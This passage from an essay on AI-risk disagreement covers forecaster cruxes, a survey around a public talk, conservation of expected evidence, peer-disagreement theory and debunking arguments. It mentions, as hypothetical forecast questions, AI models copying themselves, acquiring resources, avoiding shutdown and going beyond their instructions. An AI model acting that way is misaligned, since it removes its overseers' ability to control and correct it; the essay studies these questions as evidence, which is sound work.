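The participants looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The median sceptic thought this conclusion 1 percent likely, and the median concerned participant thought it 25 percent likely. If it were reached, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent.

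Even this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the example of a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael:

| | Chance of a positive finding | Risk now | Risk if positive | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

If METR found these abilities, Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react, so their views would move further apart. Their views would get closer only if METR didn't find the abilities, because Yael would then worry less. Some concerned participants would even be reassured if METR found them, since that would mean the tests worked and people had been warned in time.

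Other developments would change the forecasts surprisingly little. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12 percent if AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030 and at 0.10 percent if it didn't. The concerned group would be slightly less worried if it did. By these forecasts, AI's progress in mathematics since they were made should have changed the disagreement little.

The best single predictor of whether each group would change its mind was whether people like them changed theirs. The sceptics would take it seriously if superforecasters became more worried. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent if at least three of five named researchers in *AI alignment*, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their makers intend, halved their own risk estimates. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. This may be sensible, because people usually change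 their minds for a reason, and you can learn most from those whose reasoning you trust. But nobody in a group will change their mind if they all wait for the others to do so first.

More thought did sometimes change people's forecasts. The organizers asked what people would think if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. When the concerned participants had about ten minutes to answer, their median estimate of existential risk was 37 percent, higher than their starting point. When they spent about an hour, it was 17 percent, lower than their starting point, perhaps because such disasters might frighten governments into acting. After the hour, one participant said 90 percent and another said 6. The change in the median suggests that forecasts about hypothetical events like these may not be very stable, even when the overall estimates are.

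### One evening at Harvard

Compared with those eight weeks, a single evening had a large effect on people new to the subject. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

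The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies go largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, although 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The less people had heard about the subject before, the more they tended to move:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
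|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All of these groups had started with similar estimates. The "experts" were self-described, and only two of them changed their answers, so their decline could easily be due to chance.

People also felt surer of their answers after the event, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. It might be, but any persuasive talk could make people feel surer, even one that was wrong. The audience had chosen to hear about a book with an alarming title, and Soares was the speaker and an author of the survey. Some people may also have felt they ought to agree with him, though their answers were anonymous. Nobody asked them again a month later, so we don't know whether the effect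 lasted.

The survey and the adversarial collaboration are consistent with each other. Newcomers respond to an argument they are hearing for the first time, whereas people who already know it have taken it into account, so hearing it again gives them no reason to change their minds. But people who have stopped listening don't change their minds either. To tell whether someone has taken an argument into account or stopped listening, we need to know how their opinion *ought* to change.

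### Conservation of expected evidence

Probability theory puts a limit on the changes of mind that you can reasonably expect. Your present estimate must equal the average of the estimates you might have after seeing some piece of evidence, with each weighted by how likely you think it is. This is called *conservation of expected evidence*. For a claim H and a possible observation E, the formula is:

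P(H) = P(E) × P(H if E) + P(not-E) × P(H if not-E)

If you expect, on balance, that the evidence will make you more worried, you should be more worried already. You can still expect to change your mind, as long as the possible increases and decreases balance out. Yael's do: 0.315 × 30.5 + 0.685 × 19.4 comes to 22.9, her present estimate. (They had to balance, because Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the estimate after a positive finding and used this formula to calculate the other one.)

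In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to people who expect powerful AI but don't yet feel worried about it. Suppose a woman is 80 percent sure that she will see highly capable AI agents within a few years. If she does, she expects to put the chance of losing control at 40 percent, and if she doesn't, at 5 percent. Her estimate today should be:

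0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%

If her gut feeling is still 5 percent, she has made a mistake, because that figure would be right only if she were certain that the agents would never arrive. Her calm depends on not yet having seen something she expects to see, even if it feels stable and sensible. She could also fix the inconsistency by deciding that agents are less likely than she thought, or that seeing them wouldn't worry her so much, since the rule doesn't determine which of her numbers is wrong.

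The test counts equally against fear that someone expects to lose. A man might leave a talk like Soares's convinced that the danger is 60 percent, but also 90 percent sure that AI agents will spend the next five years doing useful work without any serious loss of control. If that happens, he will put the danger at 20 percent, and otherwise at 80. His estimate should already be 26 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80), so by his own standards he is too worried.

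In both cases, the expected change has to be a reasonable response to evidence. If the man's fear will fade only because he gets used to the idea, that is no reason to lower his estimate now, since getting used to a danger doesn't make it smaller. Someone who knows that frightening films always upset her doesn't have to adopt that fear in advance. People who disagree about AI will often also disagree about which of their future feelings would be reasonable, and the formula can't settle that.

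The Harvard audience may also have been rational to move mostly in one direction, since everyone heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected. But if people knew that every such talk made audiences more worried, whether or not its arguments were good, they should give less weight to how they feel afterwards.

The rule also explains part of the sceptics' stability. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1 percent can expect at most a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or more. If the chance were 11 percent, the average of their possible later estimates would be at least 0.11 percent, which is higher than their current estimate. So a very confident person should expect to change very little, and we can't call the sceptics stubborn just because they barely moved in eight weeks.

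### Insight and entrenchment

Surviving reflection and debate counts in an intuition's favour if the intuition would have been less likely to survive had it been false. A chess player who likes a move at first sight and still likes it after ten minutes' analysis has some reason for confidence, because analysis often exposes bad moves. But when an astrologer's prediction fails and he decides that the client must have got her time of birth wrong, his continued faith is no evidence for astrology, because it would have survived whatever happened.

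It therefore helps to ask people in advance what would change their minds, and then to see whether it does. The median sceptic named a result that would raise their estimate tenfold, which an entrenched person would be unlikely to do. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Claire, put the risk at one in a billion and would not have moved if the alignment researchers had become less worried. That isn't unreasonable in itself, since the estimate could hardly have gone lower, but an estimate so close to zero needs extremely good evidence, which eight weeks of discussion can't supply.

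However, what people say would change their minds is only a rough guide to what will. The concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would make little difference to their estimates, but several then lowered their estimates because policymakers had started to take AI seriously. They may have been responding sensibly to news they hadn't foreseen.

Another warning sign is when someone changes the test after seeing the result. Suppose someone said in 2023 that capable AI agents would worry her, but now that such agents are in use, she says they are only tools. She may have learned something reassuring about how they work, but if she can't explain what it was, she is probably protecting her intuition. The same goes for someone who expected a disaster by now and simply moved the date when none came.

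The sceptics and the concerned participants in the adversarial collaboration both kept their views after hearing their opponents' best arguments, so we can't tell from stability alone which group is right. At most, stability can count against an individual who would have kept their view whatever they heard. Both groups also forecast whether dozens of events would happen by the end of 2030, and participants who then change their views as much as they said they would will deserve more trust than those who don't.

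## Must a tie-breaker be independent of the theories in dispute?

When the forecasts for 2030 fall due, both groups can check the same results without accepting each other's view of AI. Many other tie-breakers are less neutral. An intuition adds little support to a theory if someone has it only because she already believes the theory. A way of choosing between two people's views is no use if it works only for someone who already agrees with one of them.

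### Intuitions that come from a theory

In *Philosophical theory and intuitional evidence* (Goldman 2002), Goldman and Joel Pust argue that an intuition about a case is evidence about the concept of the person who has it. If someone reads one of Gettier's stories and feels that the character doesn't *know*, we learn something about what she means by "know", but only if her concept produced the feeling. A philosopher who has spent ten years defending a definition of knowledge may just be reporting what the definition implies. *The Role of Theory Contamination in Intuitions* (1999) says that Goldman and Pust therefore preferred the intuitions of ordinary people, but objects that everyone's intuitions are contaminated by some theory or other.

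An intuition shaped by a theory can still be right. A radiologist sees a tumour in a grey smudge because she has learned a lot of theory, and her patients benefit from that. But she can't cite how the smudge looks to her as further evidence for her anatomy textbook, because that would count the textbook's original evidence, from dissections and biopsies, twice.

On Goldman's account, the danger intuition would be evidence about what someone means by "dangerous", which is not what Hinton and Huemer disagree about. But people can count the same evidence twice on any subject. In *Two potential problems with philosophical intuitions*, Schroer and Schroer suggest that if trained philosophers have conflicting intuitions, their theories are probably producing at least some of them. People who have studied AI for years also have conflicting intuitions about it, though the conflict doesn't show whose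 intuitions come from their theories.

Norman Daniels wanted to prevent similar double counting in wide reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives roughly this example. A man thinks that nobody should be very badly off, and he proposes this as a principle of justice. He supports it with two theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices and that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply his principle. But he believes the second theory only because he already thinks that nobody should be very badly off, so the theories add no support for the principle.

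Daniels requires the judgments supporting a background theory to differ from those supporting the principle it is used to test. The encyclopedia describes a complete separation, but his wording, quoted in *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a Harvard seminar handout, requires only that "interesting, nontrivial portions" of the two sets don't overlap. This is more realistic, since few people's beliefs separate completely. Some critics think the condition is unnecessary because anyone who invents theories to fit their judgments isn't reflecting honestly. But honest people can also find a principle that fits all their judgments by accident, and a theory with its own support helps them notice this.

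The condition applies to both sides of the AI dispute. Suppose a woman thinks that almost any goal would give an AI agent a reason to resist being switched off. This belief supports her danger intuition if she bases it on how people, companies or existing AI systems behave, but not if she holds it only because superintelligence seems so dangerous to her. Likewise, a man's theory that programs can't want anything supports the tool intuition if he got it from studying programs, but not if he got it from the feeling that software is a tool.

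### Do the AI intuitions need a theory?

People worried about machines taking over long before anyone had a theory of superintelligence. In 1863 Samuel Butler predicted in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would one day rule over people. But he based this prediction on Darwin's theory of evolution, which he applied to machines, so his worry also depended on a theory.

Nobody seems to have published a survey of whether people who know nothing of the debate think AI is dangerous. The nearest evidence is from Soares's talk at Harvard, where the newcomers were about as worried as everyone else before he began. They didn't need his arguments to feel that AI was dangerous, but they had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the title alone conveys most of the theory.

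The tool intuition is also older than modern computers. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Her claim is a theory of what computers are, and Huemer's later argument from arithmetic resembles it. Most people probably get the tool intuition from using software, not from any theory. But to extend it from spreadsheets to agents much more capable than people, they need a further belief, such as that software only follows rules programmers wrote.

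That belief is true of spreadsheets but not of language models. Companies train language models on text, and nobody writes the rules they end up following. If AI stops seeming like a tool to someone who learns this, the intuition came from the theory. If it still seems like a tool, perhaps because people own the computers and can turn them off, the intuition has some other basis. Someone can test the intuition that a superintelligence would be dangerous in a similar way, by setting aside the assumption that it would have goals of its own and noticing whether it still seems dangerous.

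### Splitting the bill

Even if both intuitions pass, people still need a fair way to choose between those who have them. Two friends finish dinner, and each works out her half of the bill in her head, including a 20 percent tip. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they checked with a calculator and found that they were right equally often. Both are sober and awake. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, thinks that the friend who got $43 should now be hardly more confident in $43 than in $45, and even most of his opponents agree.

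If a woman calculates that the answer to a sum is $43 and her friend gets a different answer, she would be cheating to conclude that her friend must have made a mistake this time because the answer is $43. That would violate Christensen's *independence principle*, which is that you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own opinion on a question when you decide how much weight to give someone else's.

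You may still rely on facts *about* your reasoning. Suppose the first friend had worked out the bill on paper, checked it several times with a calculator and got $43 every time, and the other said she had done the same and got $45. Two people who check this carefully almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking or only pretended to check. The first friend knows that she isn't joking and did check, but she can't be as sure about the other, so she can stay fairly confident in $43. Christensen points out that the first friend could have planned this argument before seeing the bill.

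In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) explains what goes wrong without such a rule. Two friends watch a series of races between two horses without being told the results. They start out thinking that they are equally good judges. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is entitled to be 70 percent confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right about 70 times. She would be more than 99.9 percent sure that she had been right more often than her friend, and would conclude that she was the better judge. But her only evidence for this would be that they disagreed, and her friend could use the same reasoning, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*, to reach the opposite conclusion.

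People can easily do the same with AI. Someone who finds the danger obvious can read ten predictions by a sceptic, mark each one wrong and conclude that the sceptic has poor judgment about technology. The sceptic can judge her predictions in the same way. None of the predictions can be checked yet, so neither of them has learned anything about the other's judgment.

Calling the other side's view absurd doesn't help much either. If your friend says your share of a modest dinner is $280, Elga thinks you can dismiss her answer, because you would have expected beforehand that an answer that struck you as insane would be wrong. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of your past disputes like this, you should think the two of you are equally likely to be right. The two sides of the AI dispute often find each other's views absurd, and nobody has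 a record of who is usually right when that happens.

### Does independence throw away good reasons?

Thomas Kelly, whom Christensen quotes, objects that the principle makes people ignore their best evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance that a claim is true. One person reads it correctly and says 20 percent, while an equally able person misreads it and says 80 percent. If they give each other's opinions equal weight, both move to 50 percent, regardless of who read the evidence correctly. Kelly complains that facts about what people believe have "completely swamped" the original evidence.

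Christensen replies that the principle covers only the evidence that comes from the disagreement. The person who said 80 percent has responded correctly to the disagreement, but he still misjudges the original evidence, so his 50 percent isn't reasonable. The person who said 20 percent has made no mistake, though she now has misleading evidence that she might have misread something.

He compares her to someone in a drug trial who has a 50 percent chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra without their noticing. That person should doubt their own answer to an algebra problem, however clear it seems. But a bystander who solves the problem can ignore which pill somebody else took. In the same way, an outsider who saw the original evidence and both opinions should give an estimate below 50 percent, because the evidence favours 20 percent and the two opinions push the estimate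 in opposite directions.

This is a good reply, and it means people who are undecided about AI should look at the arguments too, not just average the opinions of Hinton and Huemer. But it also means the independence principle can't break the tie by itself. It gives each disputant a reason to be less sure, and someone still has to examine the evidence to find out who misread it.

The principle is also too strict as it stands. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Your friend says that the ball costs 10 cents. You nearly said so too, until you noticed that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. It seems fair to conclude that she fell for the trick, even though you are relying on your own reasoning about the question in dispute. It is fair because you can show her the arithmetic, and she can check it without trusting you. *Independence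 and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents other counterexamples and a revised principle that avoids them.

### When there is no neutral ground

Elga contrasts two people who disagree about a bill but agree about arithmetic with Ann and Beth, who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some dying infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. If Ann counts all these disagreements against Beth, she can easily dismiss Beth's opinion on abortion. If she sets them all aside, Elga thinks she no longer has any definite opinion of Beth's judgment. In the same way, you can still have an opinion of Jennifer Lopez after setting aside what the tabloids print, but not after setting aside your belief that the Earth exists.

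Christensen isn't sure that Ann is left with nothing, since she may still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He thinks that neutral ground shrinks gradually as people disagree about more things. Vavova (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism*, builds on this. She compares two rules for deciding whether to move towards someone else's opinion:

- Move unless you have independent reason to think that you are the better judge.
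- Move only as far as you have independent reason to think that the other person is at least as good a judge.

Vavova rejects the rule that you should revise a disputed belief unless you have independent reason to trust yourself. Under that rule, you would have to give up all your beliefs if someone disagreed with you about everything, because you would have no independent reason left. If you instead revise a belief only when you have a positive reason to think you are mistaken, you should take it seriously when a friend who shares nearly all your moral views disagrees with you about abortion, but you can ignore a homicidal sociopath who shares none of them.

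Vavova's rule spares people from compromising with every crank they meet. But it also means the more two groups disagree about, the less each has to consider the other's views, so a group could protect its beliefs by finding more to disagree about. The rule doesn't help undecided people either. Vavova herself observes that if you know only that two people have radically different worldviews, you have no grounds for thinking they are equally likely to be right about anything.

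Robert Fogelin is more pessimistic. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985), he argues that people can argue properly only if they share many beliefs and some way of settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up, and someone who won't accept the record book isn't worth arguing with. In a *deep disagreement*, the two sides clash over the basic principles that everything else depends on. Fogelin's example is also abortion, where people can agree about when a fetus has a heartbeat or brain waves and still disagree about whether it is a person. He concludes that no rational procedure could settle such a dispute.

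Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that argument can settle even these disputes, partly because he counts a dispute as settled if both sides see that they should suspend judgment. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, points out that Fogelin can be read as claiming either that basic principles are by nature beyond argument or that the two sides have too little in common. Feldman's reply addresses the first claim.

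The AI dispute isn't deep in the way the abortion dispute is, because whether people lose control of AI agents is a question of fact, and both sides would normally accept the same logs and test results as evidence of what an agent did. They do disagree about which parts of history are a good guide to the future, as the forecasters did. But their main problem is more a shortage of evidence than a clash of basic principles, because agents that nobody has built yet have no track record.

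### The worldview charge

Sigal Samuel (2025), in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, compares reading the two sides of the debate over AI doom to looking at the drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Each side convinced her while she was reading it, but she found it hard to take both seriously at once. She concluded that they were two worldviews, each made up of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. The parts of each worldview support each other so well that a reader may not notice if one is faulty.

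Her charge is most convincing against the most confident predictions. Yudkowsky has put the chance that superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and Soares told Samuel that his figure was "above 95 percent". To reach 99.5 percent through an argument with five independent steps, like the danger argument described earlier, someone would need to be about 99.9 percent sure of each step, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that. Yudkowsky would probably say that he isn't relying on one chain, because nearly every path leads to the same result. But that is a very general belief about how the world works, which is roughly what Samuel means by a worldview.

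The tool view is open to the same charge. Samuel's title mentions only the "doomers", but her essay also describes a rival worldview, in which AI is a "normal" technology and society will adapt to it as it did to electricity. An essay in the newsletter Slow Boring makes a similar observation about "normalizers". Some of them worry about bias and others are excited about startups, but they have the same opinions about AI that they have about crypto and mobile phones. Most of the optimists among them doubt that superintelligence will arrive, rather than expecting it to go well. The normalizers may be right, but they are applying a general view of technology to a new case. That view may be harder to notice because it is so familiar.

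The tool claim is also stronger than it sounds, because anyone who accepts it must be more than 99 percent sure that people won't permanently lose control of highly capable agents. That much confidence is justified for most disasters anyone could name, but the two sides disagree partly about whether it is justified for this one.

A worldview can still be true, and people who believed that the Earth moves had a worldview too. Samuel himself advises taking each story apart and examining the pieces, which requires tests that don't depend on accepting either story.

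### Cases with no AI in them

One way to get neutral evidence is to test the general beliefs behind the two intuitions on cases that don't involve AI. Someone with the tool intuition may think that a thing without desires will stay under control. Smallpox virus has no desires or understanding, but in 1978 virus from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected and killed Janet Parker, a photographer who worked upstairs. Someone with the danger intuition may think that people can't control anything much more powerful than they are. But many countries have armies that could easily overthrow the government and have obeyed it for generations.

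Both sides can accept these examples, which disprove both general beliefs. Each side will reply that its counterexample is different from AI. A virus copies itself, unlike ordinary software. Soldiers are people with families among the citizens they might attack, and they aren't much cleverer than their ministers. These replies are reasonable, but they bring AI back into the argument, because the two sides now have to find out whether AI agents will copy themselves without permission and whether the agents will have anything like a soldier's reasons to obey. The examples don't refute either intuition, but each intuition now depends on a narrower claim that people can investigate.

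### Judges who are new to the debate

Another option is to ask people who haven't taken a side. Schroer and Schroer warn that these people's intuitions may be *muddled*, meaning that they are about something other than the question asked. When the Schroers ask beginning students whether people could be morally responsible if earlier causes determined everything they did, some students confuse this with fate, and others imagine that somebody is manipulating them. Similarly, someone new to the AI debate who says superintelligence is dangerous may be thinking of lost jobs or armed robots.

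A teacher can clear up this sort of confusion, but she has to decide which distinctions are worth explaining, and may pass on her own theory. The two sides could reduce this risk by writing the explanation together and testing whether people understand it.

Some evidence suggests that better conditions for thinking can help. If a company chairman approves a profitable plan knowing that it will harm the environment, and doesn't care, many people say he harmed it *intentionally*. But if he knows the plan will help the environment, and again doesn't care, they say he didn't help it intentionally. Philosophers are less inclined to treat the two cases differently. In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues found that ordinary people's answers came closer to those of philosophers when they judged such cases under better conditions. That makes it less likely that the philosophers'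 intuitions are only a product of their training.

If well-informed newcomers moved towards the danger intuition, its defenders would have a good answer to the charge of contamination, as would defenders of the tool intuition if the newcomers moved the other way. Either result would be weaker evidence about the future, because the newcomers, like everyone else, have never dealt with agents much more capable than people, and they could all make the same mistake.

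### Predictions agreed in advance

The friends at dinner knew they were equally good at arithmetic because they had checked their past answers with a calculator. Predictions could provide a similar check in the dispute about AI. They also answer the charge that a theory is compatible with anything that might happen. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes this charge against people who expect AI to destroy the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in how the dispute is settled. The tool view can be just as hard to refute. Whenever an agent goes beyond its instructions, someone can say that it was only a faulty tool because its makers stopped it in the end.

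Both sides can avoid this by agreeing on a question and giving their probabilities before anyone knows the answer. Take the main crux from the eight-week debate, whether testers would find that AI models can survive on their own "in the wild". The median concerned participant gave this 25 percent and the median sceptic gave it 1 percent. Consider an outsider who has no idea which of the two understands AI better:

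- If testers make the finding, the concerned participant gave it 25 times the probability that the sceptic did. The outsider should favour the concerned participant by 25 to 1.
- If they don't, the sceptic gave that outcome 99 percent and the concerned participant gave it 75. The outsider should favour the sceptic by about 1.3 to 1.

A single quiet result therefore favours the sceptic only slightly, but ten of them, on separate questions with the same forecasts, would favour the sceptic by about 16 to 1. In practice the ratio would be lower, because questions about AI tend to turn out the same way.

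The outsider can do this calculation without accepting either side's theory, as long as both sides agreed beforehand on who would run the tests and what would count as a finding. The result would show who was better at predicting AI up to 2030, but not directly who was right about agents much more capable than people, which may behave differently from any tested by then. The two sides could also make predictions about such differences, for example by forecasting whether each new generation of agents will go beyond its instructions more or less often than the last.

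## Can an intuition be discredited by explaining its origin?

Each side of the AI dispute already has an explanation for the other's intuition. One side says people fear AI because they have watched films about killer robots, and the other says people dismiss that fear because they have AI to sell. These are debunking explanations, which account for an intuition without requiring it to be true. A good one might let us choose between the intuitions without waiting for agents that don't exist yet.

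Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, examines arguments of this kind, which have two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some cause explains why a person believes that P.
2. That cause doesn't track the truth about P.
3. So the person's belief that P is unjustified.

Every belief has a cause, so the first premise alone does not discredit an intuition. A woman who believes it is raining because she can see the rain would stop believing it if the rain stopped, but a man who believes it because a hypnotist told him so would believe it on a dry day too. In *Debunking arguments*, Korman (2019) lists disputes in which philosophers argue this way, including those about colour, religion, mathematics and time.

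A belief may still be true even if its origin gives us no reason to trust it. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) distinguishes a *rebutting* defeater, which is a reason to think a claim is false, from an *undercutting* defeater, which is only a reason to distrust the source of the belief. If you learn that you think incest is wrong only because evolution or your culture made you feel that way, you lose a reason to think it wrong but gain no reason to think it permissible. Similarly, proof that films cause the intuition that AI is dangerous would not be evidence that AI is safe.

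### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known attempt to debunk an intuition concerns runaway trolleys. A trolley is about to kill five people, and you can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think you should throw the switch. In another version, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people think you shouldn't do this, although it would also kill one person and save five.

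Philosophers looked for a principle that would justify both answers. One suggestion was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means of saving the others, while throwing the switch doesn't. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the stranger on the loop. Throwing the switch then uses him as a means too, and most people still approve of it.

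The psychologist Joshua Greene asked why people have these intuitions. He suspected that the thought of killing someone with your bare hands provokes a strong emotion and the thought of throwing a switch doesn't. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer reports that Greene scanned people's brains and found more activity in areas linked to emotion when they considered "personal" harms like the push. Singer argues that we shouldn't trust the intuition against pushing, because how close you are to the person you kill makes no moral difference.

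Singer also cites Greene's finding that people who approved of the push took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome their feelings. But Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, admits that a further statistical test would have shown that the response times didn't support his theory. He says a better experiment in 2008 did support it, because a distracting task affected the speed of judgments in favour of saving more lives, but not the speed of the opposite judgments.

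Selim Berker, the philosopher Greene was answering, made the deeper objection that experiments can show what an intuition responds to, but not whether it should respond to it. To say that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, Singer and Greene need a moral intuition of their own. Berker concluded that their argument depends entirely on this intuition and that the brain scans contribute nothing.

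Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise but denies that this makes the science useless. Studies have found that a defendant's race affects juries' decisions in death-penalty cases. To conclude that those decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to be irrelevant, which no study shows. But without the studies, we wouldn't know that race was affecting the decisions.

Greene is right about juries, but his example works because nearly everyone agrees about race. He says himself that the argument would not persuade someone who defended racism. People who think it is wrong to push the stranger may likewise deny that their intuition responds to anything irrelevant, so the argument persuades mainly those who already agree with Singer. Kahane adds that arguments from evolution are hard to limit to one's opponents' beliefs. Evolution shaped our moral beliefs in general, so an argument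 that it discredits some of them may discredit the rest, including the belief that we should save as many people as possible.

Berker's objection is less serious for the AI intuitions, which are about facts. Both sides can agree that a film-maker's need for a villain has nothing to do with how AI agents will behave. But Kahane's problem recurs in another form. Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, argues that we should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic emotional reactions when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticizes his notion of unfamiliarity, but if Greene's principle is right, it counts against gut reactions on both sides, because nobody is familiar with agents much more capable than people.

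### How to explain an intuition away

Many people remember that Sonic the Hedgehog, the video-game character, collected gold coins. In fact he collected gold rings, and it was Mario who collected coins. Ichikawa (2009), in *Explaining Away Intuitions*, uses this mistake to show what a debunking explanation needs:

- The psychological claim it relies on must be true. (People do mix up the two games.)
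- The claim must predict the intuition. (Someone who mixes them up will think that Sonic collected coins.)
- The explanation must not depend on the intuition being true. (They would think so whatever Sonic collected.)

Philosophers often fail to meet even the first condition. One of Ichikawa's examples comes from Jason Stanley. Hannah urgently needs to pay in a cheque by Saturday, so she rings Bill, who says the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. She decides Bill doesn't really *know* it will be open this Saturday, and most people feel she is right. But on Stanley's theory Bill does know, because the answer doesn't matter much to him. Stanley explains the feeling away by saying that Hannah really wants to find out whether Bill's evidence would be good enough for *her*, which it wouldn't be, and that we confuse this question with whether Bill knows.

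Ichikawa tests this explanation on another case. A man who hopes to impress Katherine asks a friend whether he looks hip. Without looking up, the friend replies that Katherine is in a bad mood and nothing will impress her. If people generally confused the question they ask with the one they care about, the man would feel that he didn't look hip. He wouldn't, so the tendency that Stanley relies on doesn't seem to exist, at least in general.

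Stanley could reply that the tendency is narrower than that. Ichikawa warns that the narrower a tendency is, the less obvious it is that it is a mistake. The same is true of AI. "People exaggerate every danger" would describe an error, but it is false. The narrower claim that people think agents much more capable than themselves are dangerous may well be true, but the two sides disagree about whether those people are making an error.

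Ichikawa thinks Tamara Horowitz does better at explaining the intuition that killing someone is worse than letting someone die. She attributes it to people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Running over a healthy man counts as a loss, while rescuing five drowning swimmers counts as a gain. Psychologists had already found this tendency in choices about money, so Horowitz didn't have to invent it.

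Even an explanation that meets all three conditions may not discredit a belief. Someone who has seen many emeralds, all of them green, will conclude that all emeralds are green, and would do so even if a few undiscovered ones were not. This explanation of the belief is true, predicts the belief, and doesn't depend on the belief being true. But if it discredited the belief, it would discredit nearly everything that people learn from experience.

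A person can reject an intuition without first explaining it away. Ichikawa knows that the Earth is more than a million years old, and he would be just as sure if he couldn't explain why some people disagree. He thinks explanations are more useful to someone who has two conflicting intuitions and can't tell which to trust, as many people do about AI.

### Huemer's ranking

Huemer recommends asking which intuitions are most exposed to bias. He is answering sceptics such as Sharon Street, who argues that if most of our moral judgments are contaminated, using some of them to correct others is like cleaning dirty things with dirty tools.

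He replies with a story about six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them give the same number for the getaway car's licence plate, and the other four give four different numbers. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can be fairly sure that the two who agree are right, provided they haven't talked to each other. (People who agree about AI usually *have* talked to each other, or at least read the same books, so their agreement is worth less.)

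Huemer also replies that biases push in predictable directions. Evolution would make people favour whatever helped their ancestors to reproduce, culture would make them favour its customs, and self-interest would make them favour themselves. So he distrusts intuitions that favour any of these, and those that few people share. He also gives more weight to a large body of intuitions that fit together than to a single strong one.

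An intuition's generality also affects how reliable it is. Intuitions about particular cases are more likely to stir up emotions, while very general ones tempt people to forget the exceptions. For example, the principle that if X caused Y, then Y wouldn't have happened without X seems obvious, but it fails when two assassins shoot at the same man and the first bullet to arrive kills him, because the other bullet would have killed him anyway. Rules in between, such as "adultery is wrong", have both problems. Huemer has most confidence in *formal* intuitions, such as that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. These don't praise or condemn anything, so biases have little to influence.

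By this standard, both AI intuitions do poorly. The claim that highly capable agents are dangerous is specific enough to frighten people and general enough to have exceptions they haven't thought of. The claim that software stays under its makers' control is specific enough for companies to have a financial stake in it, and people who accept it may be thinking only of simple software like spreadsheets. The premise that AI isn't dangerous in the way feared if it stays under control would rank much higher, but both sides already accept it.

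### Four pairs of explanations

The usual explanations of the two AI intuitions match up rather well:

| Kind of cause | Danger intuition | Tool intuition |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar examples | Science fiction | Past software |
| Extrapolation | AI will be a rival, as other people are | Tomorrow will be like today |
| Feelings | A taste for disaster predictions | Discomfort with alarming conclusions |
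| Who makes the arguments | Worried people develop and spread them | Companies profit from reassurance |

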